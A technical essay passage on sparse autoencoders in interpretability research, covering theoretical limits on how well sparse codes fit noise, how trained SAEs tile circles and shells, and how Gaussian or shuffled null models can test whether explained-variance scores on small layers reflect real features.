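Their proof imagines sending a noise vector v to a receiver who has the dictionary. The sender first finds the best approximation v̂ with k directions, then transmits which subspace contains it, and finally transmits a rounded version of its position in that subspace. Claude Shannon's rate-distortion theory, which relates the length of a message to the accuracy it allows, gives the smallest total error possible for a message of that length. With R bits per coordinate, a Gaussian vector keeps an unexplained fraction of at least 2^(−2R). The total error has two perpendicular parts, the error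 of the sparse approximation and the error of rounding, and the theory also shows how small the rounding error can be made. Subtracting the second part from the smallest possible total leaves a lower bound on the first. (The message is only a device for the proof, and the final bound places no limit on the precision of the coefficients.)

For a Gaussian vector with variance σ² in each of its d coordinates, the result is

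(1/d) E‖v − v̂‖² ≥ σ² × J^(−2/(d−k)) × (k/d)^(k/(d−k)) × (1 − k/d), with J = (m choose k)

where E is the average over noise vectors. Dividing by σ² gives the smallest possible unexplained fraction. The bound allows signed coefficients and an exhaustive search for the best k directions, so it holds all the more for an SAE, which has neither.

Suppose a code has 64 directions in four dimensions and uses two for each point (d = 4, m = 64, k = 2). There are 2,016 pairs of directions, so the bound on the unexplained fraction is 1/(4 × 2,016), or 0.012%. The bound therefore allows a code to explain up to 99.99% of pure noise. An exhaustive search over random directions could come close to that. In four dimensions, the unexplained fraction for a single random plane is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so the best of 2,016 planes leaves about 0.05% unexplained. If both coefficients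 must be positive, only about a quarter of the planes are usable for a given point, and the unexplained fraction rises to about 0.2%.

The Gemma SAEs of Korznikov and colleagues are a large case, with d = 2,304 and m = 73,728. At their lowest setting, k = 80 active latents, the bound implies that no dictionary of that size can explain more than about 51% of Gaussian noise. At k = 320, the limit rises to 92%.

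Both figures are upper bounds, not predictions of what an SAE would achieve on noise. The 4,608 latents that point both ways along each axis would explain about 22% of the variance at k = 80 and 53% at k = 320, and an SAE can exactly implement the encoder this requires. The best possible score on Gaussian noise lies between these values and the bounds. So even in 2,304 dimensions, an SAE with an L0 of 320 could explain half the variance of data that has no features.

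The number of bits needed to identify the active latents, divided by d, helps explain these differences. Choosing one of 16 directions in a plane takes 4 bits, or 2 bits per dimension. Choosing 80 of 73,728 latents takes about 899 bits, but in a space of 2,304 dimensions that is only 0.39 bits per dimension. At k = 320, it is 1.29 bits per dimension. A wide dictionary in a small space therefore offers more choices for each coordinate that must be reproduced.

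### How close a dictionary can come to the bound

Other work supports the bound and shows when a code can reach it. Akçakaya and Tarokh obtained a similar limit by a different method in *Performance Bounds on Sparse Representations Using Redundant Frames*. They generalised the cap from the points near one direction to the points near a k-dimensional subspace, calculated its area, and multiplied by the number of subspaces. They used complex vectors, but the reasoning is the same as for the caps at the start of this section. Fletcher and colleagues also tested their bound in simulations, including with noise in 100 dimensions and one active direction. The simulated errors were always above the bound and fell at a similar rate as the dictionary grew.

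Jeong and Kim (2009), in *Sparse Linear Representation*, proved that the bound is tight in the limit of large d if the dictionary grows exponentially with d and k stays fixed. Their method finds the best single direction for a signal, subtracts its contribution, and repeats this on the remainder. If each step leaves at most a fraction D of the squared error, k steps leave at most D^k of it. They conclude that, roughly speaking, every signal is sparse if the dictionary is exponentially large in the dimension. Such a dictionary may have a few thousand directions for d = 8, which is easy to build, but for d = 768 it is generally impractical.

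Codes with a large k can also reach the Gaussian limit. In *The Rate-Distortion Function and Excess-Distortion Exponent of Sparse Regression Codes*, Venkataramanan and Tatikonda (2014) studied random dictionaries whose size grows only as a power of d. They divided the dictionary into sections and used one direction from each, all with the same coefficient. These codes achieve the best error that rate-distortion theory allows for Gaussian data when the number of active directions is proportional to d/log d. So the dictionary doesn't need to be exponentially large if the number of active directions can grow almost as fast as d.

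This result assumes a search over every permitted combination of directions, which Venkataramanan and Tatikonda acknowledge is impractical. An SAE encoder does not search, so it will usually miss the best combination. This is a reason to expect SAEs to do worse on high-dimensional noise than is theoretically possible, although we cannot tell from the theory how much worse.

### Noise can hide the right direction

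The data so far have contained no features. Fletcher and colleagues also considered signals that each lie along one direction of a known dictionary, with Gaussian noise added to every coordinate. Choosing the nearest direction then tests whether sparse coding can identify the right one.

One simulation used four dimensions and between 4 and 80 widely separated directions. When the noise was weak, the nearest direction was usually the right one, and projecting onto it removed three quarters of the noise. When the noise was strong, projection removed less of it if there were more directions, because some direction almost always lay close to the noisy point. At intermediate noise levels, projection could increase the error by moving the point towards a wrong direction.

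For large random dictionaries, they derived a critical ratio of signal power to noise power. As d and m grow together with this ratio held fixed, the nearest direction is almost always wrong below it and almost always right above it. Their formula puts the critical ratio at about 18 for 1,000 directions in five dimensions and about 2.4 for 1,000 directions in ten. For 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions it is about 0.006, so the right direction could be found even if the noise had more than a hundred times the power of the signal. (These values are calculated from the published formula. In five or ten dimensions the change from wrong to right is gradual, but the simulations agree closely with the predicted error rates.)

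The comparison makes high-dimensional spaces look better than they would be for an SAE in practice, because it assumes that only one direction is active and that the dictionary already contains it. Still, it shows that the problem in small spaces goes beyond an inflated score. Even when a wide dictionary contains the true directions, each has so many close neighbours in a small space that moderate noise makes the wrong latent fire.

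### The error that wider autoencoders do not remove

Noise in a large space is hard to code sparsely, which may explain a pattern in the SAEs that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4. They fitted a formula for the reconstruction error as a function of m and k, and it worked much better with an "irreducible" term, the error that remains however many latents the autoencoder has. Their fitted values put this term at about 20% of the variance for k = 32, and it falls slowly as k increases, to about 16% at k = 512. With 16 million latents and k = 32, the formula gives a total error of about 30%, two thirds of which is the irreducible term.

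Gao and colleagues were at first unsure that such a term should exist. One possibility they suggest is that the activations contain other kinds of structure, with unstructured noise as the extreme case. Noise would be much harder to model than sparse features. Its error would fall with m at an exponent close to zero, so it would look constant over any practical range of sizes.

Fletcher and colleagues' bound supports this reasoning when k is small compared with d. For a large dictionary of size m, the bound scales as m^(−2k/(d−k)). With k = 32 and d = 768, the exponent is about −0.09, so doubling the dictionary lowers the bound by only 6%. The bound would fall even more slowly in a larger space with the same k. In a plane with one active latent, going from 8 latents to 64 reduces the error on isotropic noise from 5% to less than 0.1%, so noise in a two-unit layer would leave no visible floor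 in the error.

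## What trained autoencoders do on circles, spheres and shells

The scores calculated so far are for well-placed dictionaries, and some assume an exhaustive search for the best latents. A trained SAE has to learn its directions by gradient descent, and its encoder switches each latent on or off based on a single weighted sum. Training may therefore miss a good tiling even when one exists. In experiments on simple shapes, it sometimes finds one and sometimes doesn't.

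### Circles and hollow spheres

Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on points from a circle in the plane. Each latent fired on an arc of the circle, and the arcs were shorter in wider SAEs. The total loss fell slightly as width increased and levelled off after a few dozen latents.

They then trained SAEs on hollow spheres in more dimensions, where every point is at distance 1 from the origin. Each SAE trained with λ = 0.1 for 12,000 steps of 2,048 points, about 25 million points in all. On the higher-dimensional spheres, the loss was still falling very slowly at 10,000 latents. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, it was roughly proportional to m^(−0.05) between 100 and 10,000 latents, so an SAE with ten times as many latents had a loss about 11% lower.

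These curves show total loss, including the L1 penalty, rather than explained variance at a fixed L0, so the exponent of 0.05 can't be compared with the exponents for unexplained variance in the previous section. The two measures can behave quite differently. For example, a dictionary for an eight-dimensional space might have 16 latents, one in each direction along every axis. At λ = 0.1, the best code for this dictionary subtracts 0.05 from the size of each coordinate, which is exactly what a ReLU encoder with a bias of −0.05 does. On the unit sphere, this code explains at least 98% of the variance with an L0 of about 7 (calculated, not measured). Thousands more latents could add at most two percentage points, so most of the loss they could still remove is the L1 penalty.

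### What the L1 penalty charges for an exact code

For a point in the plane at distance r from the origin, adding up the two amounts in the exact code given earlier and averaging over the gap between neighbouring directions gives

mean L1 cost = r × tan(π/m) / (π/m)

The sum of the activations is 1.27r with four directions, 1.05r with eight and 1.006r with 24. It can never fall below r, because steps with a total length of less than r cannot reach a point at distance r. The L1 penalty therefore favors extra directions even when four already reconstruct everything, but the further reduction soon becomes negligible. This fits the circle experiment, in which the loss stopped improving after a few dozen latents.

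In more dimensions there is more to save. Latents along the axes cost 1.5r on average in three dimensions, 2.0r in six and 2.3r in eight, and the minimum is still r. Reaching it takes far more directions than in the plane, since every point needs one close by. That may be why the loss on the larger spheres was still creeping down at 10,000 latents. (The cost formula and these figures are calculations from the geometry.)

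Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version of the incentive. Their points are spread uniformly over a sphere of radius t in the d-dimensional subspace of one feature, and their dictionary starts with d perpendicular directions that span the subspace. The loss is half the squared error plus λ times the L1 norm of the code, and each point gets the code that minimises it. Coefficients may be positive or negative. If every coordinate of a point is larger than λ in absolute value, the best code in the starting dictionary falls short by λ in each coordinate, so the leftover error is a diagonal vector of length λ√d. Adding a direction along that diagonal lowers the loss whenever d is at least 2, because raising its coefficient slightly from zero reduces the error term at a rate of λ√d and increases the penalty at a rate of only λ.

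The proof extends to any direction in the subspace that isn't already in the basis, provided λ is below t/√d. It also covers dictionaries of fixed width. If a dictionary consists of the basis plus spare copies of its directions, turning one copy by any small amount towards the diagonal lowers the average loss, so the dictionary isn't a local minimum that would trap gradient descent. The proof guarantees only a small reduction in loss, but the actual reduction can be much larger. In the plane, adding one diagonal direction cuts the mean L1 norm of an exact code from 1.27r to 1.16r.

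The same arithmetic applies to features that do lie along single directions. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Composed Features in Small Toy Models* (Anders, Neo and colleagues, 2024) reported an early example, in which SAEs trained on a toy network with two hidden dimensions learned directions for combinations of features. Suppose two features with perpendicular directions are both present at strength 1. Coding them separately takes two latents and gives an L1 norm of 2, while coding them with a single direction halfway between takes one latent and gives an L1 norm of 1.41. If the two features often occur together, the composed direction lowers both parts of the loss and L0, even though the network has no such feature.

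### Shells stop at twice the dimension

When Michaud and colleagues trained the same ReLU SAEs on thick shells, with points at distances between 0.5 and 2 from the origin, the loss instead stopped falling at about 2d latents. They suggest that the SAEs had learned a basis, with two opposite latents for each axis. The loss of JumpReLU SAEs trained with a different, tanh-based sparsity penalty also levelled off at roughly 2d latents on shells.

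Michaud and colleagues consider the shell more realistic, since a feature can be present to different degrees. Their paper was motivated by the worry that wide SAEs waste latents on tiling, and they call the plateau probably the strongest argument against that worry.

This plateau appears to conflict with the theorem of Dalili and Mahdavi, and the theorem's assumption of a fixed radius doesn't explain the difference. A shell is made up of concentric spheres. If every point had its best possible code, adding a direction would lower the loss on each sphere with a large enough radius and raise it on none, so tiling would lower the loss on a shell as well. The plateau must therefore come from something the theorem leaves out, either the encoder or the course of training.

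### An explanation from the encoder

A ReLU latent fires when a weighted sum exceeds a threshold, so on a given circle it fires along a fixed arc. If 24 latents are evenly spaced on the unit circle and each fires within 15° of its direction, two are active almost everywhere. With encoder rows of length one, this requires a threshold of cos 15°, or 0.966. With the same threshold, no latent fires at any radius below 0.966, and at radius 2 each latent fires within 61° of its direction, so about eight are active. Finer tilings are more sensitive to radius because their thresholds are closer to the full radius. JumpReLU latents have the same problem.

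Without a bias, the set of active latents no longer depends on the radius, but each ReLU latent then fires on half of the space. It turns out that extra width is useless to such an SAE. Let w be the encoder rows and u the directions. Because ReLU(a) − ReLU(−a) = a for any number a, the reconstructions of x and −x differ by

x̂(x) − x̂(−x) = (w₁·x)u₁ + (w₂·x)u₂ + … + (wₘ·x)uₘ

If the SAE reconstructs both points exactly, the left side is 2x. The sum on the right is then twice the identity map, and taking the trace gives w₁·u₁ + … + wₘ·uₘ = 2d. Since each u has length one, the lengths of the encoder rows must add up to at least 2d. On isotropic data, the mean value of a latent with no bias is proportional to the length of its encoder row. So no dictionary, whatever its width, can have a lower mean L1 penalty than 2d latents along the axes with rows of length one. This also holds if the SAE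 trades some reconstruction accuracy for a lower penalty. In the plane, the lowest possible mean L1 penalty with four or more latents is 4/π (about 1.27) times the radius.

A ReLU SAE needs a bias to gain from tiling, and a bias works properly at only one radius. That would produce a plateau at 2d on thick shells and a slow decline on hollow spheres, which is what Michaud and colleagues saw. This explanation is an inference from the geometry, not a published finding. It doesn't rule out small gains from an encoder that gives different latents different biases, and it doesn't show whether gradient descent could find them.

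TopK selection avoids the problem, because without a bias the radius doesn't affect which latents are selected. A TopK SAE can therefore tile a shell as easily as a circle, and with k = 1 and 24 evenly spaced directions it would explain 99.4% of the variance of either. Bhalla and colleagues found that TopK latents divide a region of Llama's activations by angle, while L1 latents divide it by straight boundaries. This is consistent with the explanation above but doesn't test it. Training both kinds of SAE on shells of increasing thickness would test it directly.

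### TopK on shapes with known dimensions

A TopK SAE that can tile a shape won't necessarily do so. The L1 argument gives no reason to expect tiling from TopK training, and Dalili and Mahdavi say explicitly that their result doesn't show that such training must produce a fragmented dictionary.

In one demonstration, SAEs with 256 latents were trained on a circle, a sphere and a helix placed in a 64-dimensional space with 5% noise. ReLU, TopK and BatchTopK SAEs all tiled the shapes, assigning latents to local regions. The TopK and BatchTopK SAEs had four active latents per input, more than the two or three dimensions each shape occupies, so they could have reconstructed each shape from a handful of latents along its axes. But with 256 latents, a fine tiling also has almost no error. The TopK loss is therefore nearly the same for both solutions, and which one training reaches may well depend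 on the latents' random starting directions.

A second experiment by Dalili and Mahdavi constrained TopK more tightly. Each activation was the sum of four features out of 256, plus weak noise, in 768 dimensions. Each feature occupied a known subspace of 1 to 16 dimensions. The SAE had 4,096 latents. The count in the table is the number of latents responsible for 90% of the SAE's contribution within a feature's subspace.

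| Dimension of the feature | Latents per feature, L0 = 64 | Variance explained in its subspace, L0 = 64 | Latents per feature, L0 = 32 | Variance explained in its subspace, L0 = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 99.5% | 2.0 | 99.6% |
| 4 | 8.1 | 98.1% | 8.0 | 98.5% |
| 8 | 17.9 | 96.6% | 15.0 | 96.7% |
| 12 | 25.9 | 94.6% | 22.7 | 94.3% |
| 16 | 31.8 | 92.6% | 646.8 | 47.1% |

At an L0 of 64, the latent counts are close to 2d throughout, the same number at which ReLU SAEs levelled off on shells. Halving L0 left about eight active latents for each feature present, and the 16-dimensional features were split across hundreds of latents. This is expected from the covering theorem, which requires many more directions once k falls below d. The poor reconstruction shows that even hundreds of latents were far too few.

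The tidy counts at the higher L0 are weaker evidence that TopK tends to learn a basis, because the dictionary had few latents to spare for tiling. Its 4,096 latents for 256 features come to only 16 per feature, about twice the dimension of a typical feature. A wide SAE on a small layer has many more latents to spare.

### Capture, shattering and dilution

Bhalla and colleagues built a larger benchmark of this kind with 48 known manifolds, their term for smooth, low-dimensional shapes. It includes six versions each of circles, spheres, tori, Möbius strips, Swiss rolls, helices, flat discs and line segments. They rescaled all the shapes to the same average size and placed them at random orientations in 128 dimensions. Each activation is the sum of points from four of the 48 manifolds. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 latents and no encoder bias on two million of these sums, with k between 3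 and 25.

They distinguish three ways in which an SAE can represent a manifold:

- In capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the subspace containing the shape, and the same group fires for every point on it.
- In shattering, different parts of the shape activate almost entirely different latents.
- In dilution, the sets of active latents overlap heavily, but no group as small as the dimension of the subspace accounts for the shape.

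A circle coded by its axes is close to the first case, and one coded by its nearest direction is the second. To measure capture, Bhalla and colleagues chose a few decoder directions for each manifold, set all other latents to zero, and checked how much of the manifold's contribution the remaining latents reconstructed.

Low values of k gave shattering, high values gave dilution, and values in between gave capture. Capture was best near k = 4 by the reconstruction measure. A second measure, based on which latents tend to fire together or exclude each other, gave the cleanest groups at a k of about 8 to 16. This range is easier to reconcile with the geometry. The eight types of shape need between one and four dimensions each, with an average of about 2.6, so the four manifolds in an activation need ten or eleven coordinates in total. At k = 4 the SAE has one active latent per manifold, which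 is too few to span most of them.

Explained variance alone is not enough to choose k in this benchmark. An SAE may reconstruct a shape well in any of the three ways, and once k is large enough for a basis, raising it further improves reconstruction but spreads each shape over more latents.

The benchmark could also partly test the encoder explanation. Radius is fixed on its circles but varies on its flat discs, so if the explanation is right, ReLU and TopK SAEs should differ more on the discs than on the circles. But every activation also contains three other shapes, which shift the pre-activations, so data with only one shape per activation would make a cleaner test.

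### Tiling inside a large dictionary

In a language model, tiling is a concern more because it uses up latents than because it inflates a score. Michaud and colleagues model an SAE as dividing its latents among features of different frequency. They assume that the i-th most common feature appears with a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and that n latents reduce a feature's loss to n^(−β). If β is larger than α, the number of features found grows in proportion to the width of the SAE. If β is smaller, it grows only as the width to the power (1+β)/(1+α), because splitting a common feature more finely reduces the loss more than finding a rare one.

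If β is 0.05, as on the hollow spheres, and α is 0.5, an SAE ten times as wide would find only five times as many features. In one of their simulations, a single common manifold took up so many latents that an SAE with 100 million latents found about 3 million features. All the values of α they consider are above this β of 0.05, though they call these estimates speculative. The problem would disappear if real manifolds behaved like the shells, where the loss stops falling at 2d latents. They leave open which case describes real models.

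They also looked for direct signs of tiling in published SAEs for Gemma-2-2B. Latents that finely tile a low-dimensional shape should have neighbours pointing almost the same way, but few latents had such neighbours. Some of the SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a cosine similarity above 0.97 to their nearest neighbour. This corresponds to an angle of 14° or less, about the spacing of 25 evenly spread directions in a plane. In the one SAE they examined more closely, each such neighbour was dead, meaning it never fired in over 250 million tokens of text. SAEs they trained on the image network Inception-v1 had many more close pairs, but these could be duplicates.

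Latents without close neighbours can still tile a manifold more coarsely. Bhalla and colleagues compared several ways of grouping the latents that represent colours, days and temperatures in Llama 3.1 8B. Similarity of direction failed to recover the groups, and grouping latents by how they fire worked better. They also found dilution in the same model. A few latents reconstructed only part of a manifold, and the score kept rising as more were kept, levelling off well after their number had passed the manifold's dimension. For calendar years, individual latents responded to limited stretches, to a decade, or to years with the same final digit.

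Their comparison of SAEs trained in different ways is relevant to the claim that individual directions are partly arbitrary. The directions matched poorly from one SAE to another, and so did the latents' activity on random text. But on inputs from a single manifold, the codes as a whole agreed well. The SAEs preserved the same shape but divided it up differently, much as two rotated dictionaries do with a circle.

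### Groups of directions as a remedy

Dalili and Mahdavi propose subspace-aware sparse autoencoders (SASA), which divide the latents into groups of equal width so that each group can span several directions, where a single latent has only one. On each input, the encoder computes a vector of coefficients for every group, keeps the groups whose vectors have the largest norms, and sets the others to zero. Coefficients inside an active group can be positive or negative and have no sparsity penalty, so a single group of width two can represent every point on a circle. A penalty on each group's combined encoder and decoder matrices shrinks dimensions that the group doesn't need.

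The best possible SASA for a single feature spread evenly over a sphere provably uses one group, if the group is wide enough and the penalty isn't too strong. The proof doesn't cover several features at once, but in the demonstration with the circle, sphere and helix, one group did respond across the whole of each shape.

Experiments on GPT-2 small compared SASA with TopK, BatchTopK and a nested design called Matryoshka, each with 24,576 directions and an L0 of 120. SASA reached that L0 with 20 active groups of six directions. A linear classifier given six coordinates identified which member of a family an input mentioned, such as which weekday, with 86.2% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the best alternative. SASA also had less absorption, in which a feature's main latents don't activate on an input that contains the feature and other latents activate instead. On a test using the first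 letters of words, absorption in its strict form occurred 8.7% of the time, compared with 21.4% for the best alternative.

SASA did worse than the other SAEs on reconstruction. Dalili and Mahdavi replaced the original activation with each SAE's output and measured how well GPT-2 predicted the next token, where 0% is its performance with the activation set to zero and 100% is its performance with the original. SASA scored 98.7% and the others 99.6% or 99.7%, so SASA's shortfall from 100% was three to four times as large. With half as many directions and an L0 of 30, it scored 95.8%, while the others scored 98.7% or more. Written descriptions also predicted the activity of SASA's groups slightly less well than that of ordinary latents, perhaps because one description has to cover several related values. Ranking the designs by reconstruction at a given L0 would put SASA last, despite its better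 results on absorption and family members.

Using groups does not make the scores more reliable in a small space. The comparison on GPT-2 is fair because it counts every coordinate in an active group towards L0. Counting active groups instead would make a perfect score trivial, because a single group of width eight can reconstruct any data from an eight-unit layer exactly, including noise.

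## Gaussian and shuffled activations as null models for a small hidden layer

Take a hidden layer with eight units, whose principal components hold 60, 25, 8, 4, 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5% of the variance. Someone trains an SAE with 32 latents on it and gets an explained variance of 0.85 at an L0 of 1. Nearly all of that score follows from the eight percentages. (Numbers in this section that come without a named source are calculations, not published measurements.)

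The first two components span a plane that holds 85% of the variance. Spread 32 directions evenly around this plane, and give each activation the direction nearest to its projection onto the plane. That direction is never more than 5.6° from the projection, so it captures at least cos²(π/32), or 99.0%, of the projection's squared length. Hence

explained variance ≥ 0.85 × cos²(π/32) = 0.842

The calculation uses only the spectrum and the fact that the data are centred, so it holds for a trained network's activations, Gaussian noise and any other centred data with these eight variances. The rotation argument used for the plane raises the figure slightly, because at least one rotation of the 32 directions must explain 84.7% or more.

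Extra active latents raise this floor quickly, because two latents with opposite directions can represent a whole component with only one of them active at a time.

| Latents | L0 | Where the directions lie | Explained variance, any data with this spectrum | Most that real activations could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | Both ways along the first component | 60% | 40 points |
| 4 | 1 | Evenly around the first plane | at least 69.6% | 30.4 points |
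| 8 | 1 | Evenly around the first plane | at least 80.8% | 19.2 points |
| 32 | 1 | Evenly around the first plane | at least 84.7% | 15.3 points |
| 6 | 3 | Both ways along three components | 93% | 7 points |
| 8 | 4 | Both ways along four components | 97% | 3 points |
| 16 | 8 | Both ways along all eight | 100% | 0 points |

The last column is the largest possible lead of real activations over a null with the same spectrum, assuming the SAE trained on the null reaches the floor. At an L0 of 4, this lead can't exceed three points, whatever the layer computes.

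### Four null models

The floor is only a lower limit. Finding an SAE's actual score requires training it on a null model, and for a small layer there are four obvious ones to choose from.

| Null model | How to make it | What it keeps | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic Gaussian | Draw every unit independently from the same normal distribution | The dimension and the total variance | The spectrum and everything else |
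| Matched Gaussian | Draw from a normal distribution with the activations' mean and covariance | The mean, the spectrum and the principal components | Clusters, rays, heavy tails, zeros and all dependence beyond correlation |
| Shuffled units | Permute each unit's values across inputs, with a different permutation for each unit | Each unit's own distribution, zeros included | All dependence between units, correlations included |
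| Shuffled component scores | Measure each activation along the principal components, permute each set of scores separately, and rotate back | The mean, the spectrum (almost exactly) and the distribution of each score | Dependence between the scores |

A hypothetical example shows how much the choice of null model matters. Suppose that exactly one of the first two components is active on each input, that each is active half the time, and that the active one takes a Gaussian value. The other six components vary independently. Four directions, the positive and negative directions of each of the first two components, then explain 85.0% of the variance at an L0 of 1.

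The same four directions explain 71.9% on the matched Gaussian. Shuffling the component scores gives 78.4%, because each score is still zero on half of the inputs and only a quarter of the shuffled activations have both components active. On isotropic noise the figure is 20%. The figure for the data is therefore higher than these three by 13, 7 and 65 percentage points, respectively. Only the first two differences give information about how the components combine or how their values are distributed.

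### Where the nulls mislead

The isotropic null is too easy to beat for any layer with a steep spectrum. In eight dimensions, 32 directions can explain at most 53% of isotropic noise at an L0 of 1. They can explain at least 84% of a matched Gaussian with the spectrum above, so even this noise would beat the isotropic null by at least 31 points.

Shuffling the units can cause the same problem less visibly. If the eight units have equal variances, removing their correlations leaves equal variance in every direction. The first two principal components then hold 25% of the variance instead of 85%, and most of the gap between the real and shuffled scores comes from the lost correlations. A researcher who shuffles units should compare the covariance spectra of the real and shuffled activations before comparing scores.

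With ReLU units, the shuffled null can also make a real layer look less structured than it is. Suppose a layer has eight units, each zero on 90% of inputs. After shuffling, 43% of the activation vectors are zero in every unit, 38% have one active unit, and only 19% have two or more. Eight latents, one for each unit, reconstruct all of them perfectly with an average L0 of 0.8. Because the shuffled data are themselves sparse, a real layer whose features lie along its units may score no better than this null. Such a tie would not show that the layer is no better than noise.

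Some operations that sound like nulls change nothing. Applying the same permutation to every unit only reorders whole activations, and the SAE trains on the same set of points as before. Rotating the space doesn't help either, since an SAE can rotate its encoder rows and its directions to match, which leaves every latent and every error as it was. (Common optimisers such as Adam treat each coordinate separately, so a trained SAE may differ slightly after a rotation.)

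Shuffling the latents of a trained SAE is a different test. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) reassigns each latent's value to another latent by a fixed permutation, which preserves L0 and the values, and reports that reconstruction gets worse. The paper correctly concludes that the correspondence between values and latents matters for reconstruction, but this would be equally true of an SAE trained on noise. For 32 evenly spaced directions on isotropic noise in a plane, a random permutation lowers the average explained variance from 99.7% to about −100%, because most values multiply the wrong direction.

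### The comparison step by step

The matched Gaussian is the best default, with shuffled component scores as a second null if the scores have heavy tails or clusters. The procedure is the same for both:

1. Split the activations into a training set and a held-out set. If neighbouring inputs resemble each other, as video frames do, assign whole blocks to one set or the other.
2. Estimate the mean, covariance and principal components from the training set, and make a null training set and a null held-out set of the same sizes. For a shuffled null, permute the two sets separately.
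3. Train the same SAE design on real and null data, with the same scaling, the same number of steps and the same search over learning rates.
4. Use the same widths and the same L0 values for both. TopK fixes L0 directly. With an L1 penalty, the same λ gives different L0 values on different data, so train at several values of λ and compare where L0 agrees.
5. Repeat everything with several SAE seeds and, if the dataset is small, several draws of the null.
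6. Compute explained variance on the held-out sets and subtract the null's curve from the real one at each width and L0.

Held-out data matter because an SAE with as many latents as training inputs could memorise every input by giving each its own direction, even if the inputs are noise. The held-out inputs should still come from the same source as the training inputs. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) tests real SAEs against a set of conditions that the features of an optimal dictionary must satisfy. The SAEs pass on the dataset they were trained on and fail increasingly as the test data become more distant from it.

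A difference in score is worth interpreting only if it is larger than the spread over seeds. If retraining with a new seed moves the score by half a point, a lead of 0.3 points is weak evidence of a real difference.

### Why narrow dictionaries tell more

Four directions explain 13 percentage points more of the one-component-at-a-time data than of the matched Gaussian. With thirty-two evenly spaced directions in the same plane, the gap shrinks to 0.3 points (85.0% for the structured data and about 84.7% for the Gaussian), much as it did for the five-ray data in a plane.

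A trained SAE might recover part of the difference. Four directions are enough to cover the plane in the structured data, so training could tilt the other 28 towards the remaining six components, which hold 15% of the variance. Fewer latents would be free for this in the Gaussian data. It is hard to predict how much of this gradient descent would achieve, which is a reason to run the comparison instead of relying on the calculation.

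For this layer, widths from about 4 to 16 and L0 values from 1 to 3 leave the most room for the real and null curves to differ. A researcher planning to use a wider SAE should test that width too, because a null is informative only at the widths where it was run. If the curves meet at 32 latents but separate at six, the separation at six is the better evidence about the layer, and the wider SAE's scores remain uninformative.

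### Reading the difference

If the real and null curves coincide, explained variance and L0 carry no information about features at those settings. The layer may still have features. A feature along the eighth component can't change explained variance by more than half a point, however much the later layers depend on it. The activations may also be the sum of many features that are active together, and such sums tend towards a Gaussian distribution even when every feature is real. Finding these features would take other evidence, such as the results of interventions on the network.

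A gap between the activations and the null shows that they differ in some way that suits a sparse code, but it doesn't prove that the activations contain features. Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022), in *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, reported that a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty recovered the known features of a toy dataset. A commenter suggested checking for strong false positives by trying the method on data that clearly lack many features, such as a mixture of a dozen Gaussians or random points in a square, where there is a lot of room "in the corners". No one seems to have published the results of such a test, but for the square, most of the answer follows from the geometry.

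Points spread evenly over a square have the same variance in every direction, so their spectrum matches that of isotropic noise. Thirty-two evenly spaced directions explain at least 99% of the variance at an L0 of 1, so treating that score as evidence of 32 features would be a false positive. Four directions do distinguish the square from noise. They explain 87.5% of its variance when they point at the corners and 75% when they point at the sides, compared with 81.8% for a Gaussian in either orientation.

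An SAE with four latents would therefore tend to find the corners, and it would score almost six points higher than on the matched Gaussian. But the data consist of two independent coordinates, and none of the four directions corresponds to either one. Shuffling each coordinate separately reveals the problem, because the shuffled data still form a square and the score is exactly the same.

Patterns among the latents need the same caution as scores. SAE features can split without limit, and pairs of opposite latents can be active on most inputs. Dorrell's conditions explain these and other familiar oddities as consequences of the training objective. An SAE trained on the null may well show them too, and checking for them requires no further training.

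### Published comparisons with Gaussian data

In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) made a similar comparison for two large vision networks, SigLIP and DINOv2, which represent each image patch as a vector of 768 numbers. Li trained ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty on activations from both networks. For each of two settings, Li trained five more SAEs on Gaussian vectors with the same covariance as the real activations and scored them on held-out Gaussian vectors.

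| Setting | Data | Variance left unexplained | Active latents per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | Real | 9.6% | 223 |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 latents | Matched Gaussian | 10.6% | 819 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | Real | 4.5% | 76 |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 latents | Matched Gaussian | 7.4% | 376 |

All the SAEs were trained with the same penalty, so L0 differs between real and Gaussian data and the scores don't compare them at equal sparsity. The direction of the result is still clear, because the real activations give both lower L0 and higher explained variance. Results varied little across seeds, with the L0 of the SigLIP Gaussian SAEs staying between 817 and 822. SigLIP activations beat Gaussian noise by only one percentage point in explained variance. Nearly all of the difference is in L0, and the Gaussian SAE uses more active latents than the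 space has dimensions.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, 2025) came closer to comparing whole curves. They generated toy activations in 256 dimensions from 512 known directions, with about five active at a time, and made a Gaussian control with the same mean and standard deviation. They trained ReLU SAEs on 10,000 points with ten seeds, varied the L1 coefficient from 0.001 to 100, and evaluated on a held-out tenth of the data. At the same explained variance, the SAE codes were much sparser for the toy data than for the control.

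They then repeated the experiment on GloVe vectors, which represent words as points in 50, 100, 200 or 300 dimensions, using 400,000 data points and one seed. In 300 dimensions, the gap between the word vectors and the control was smaller than for the toy data. The control may have matched the word vectors' standard deviations but ignored correlations between coordinates. If so, its spectrum would be flatter than that of the word vectors, which could explain some of the gap.

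Both studies used far larger spaces than an eight-unit layer. No one appears to have published an SAE trained on activations shuffled unit by unit, or a matched null for a layer with about eight units. The SAEs mentioned earlier that worked in two or four dimensions had no such control.

*PHYSSAE* (Patil, Eshwar and Honnavar, 2026) shows why a null model would help. It trained SAEs with 512 latents on moderately small layers, of 128 units, in networks that solve differential equations. The L1 coefficient was chosen to give between 77 and 141 active latents, which the paper describes as 15 to 28% of the dictionary but which is also 60 to 110% of the layer's dimension. An SAE could copy any 128-unit layer exactly with 256 latents and an L0 of 128, so at the upper end of that range even a perfect reconstruction would not require any structure in the activations.

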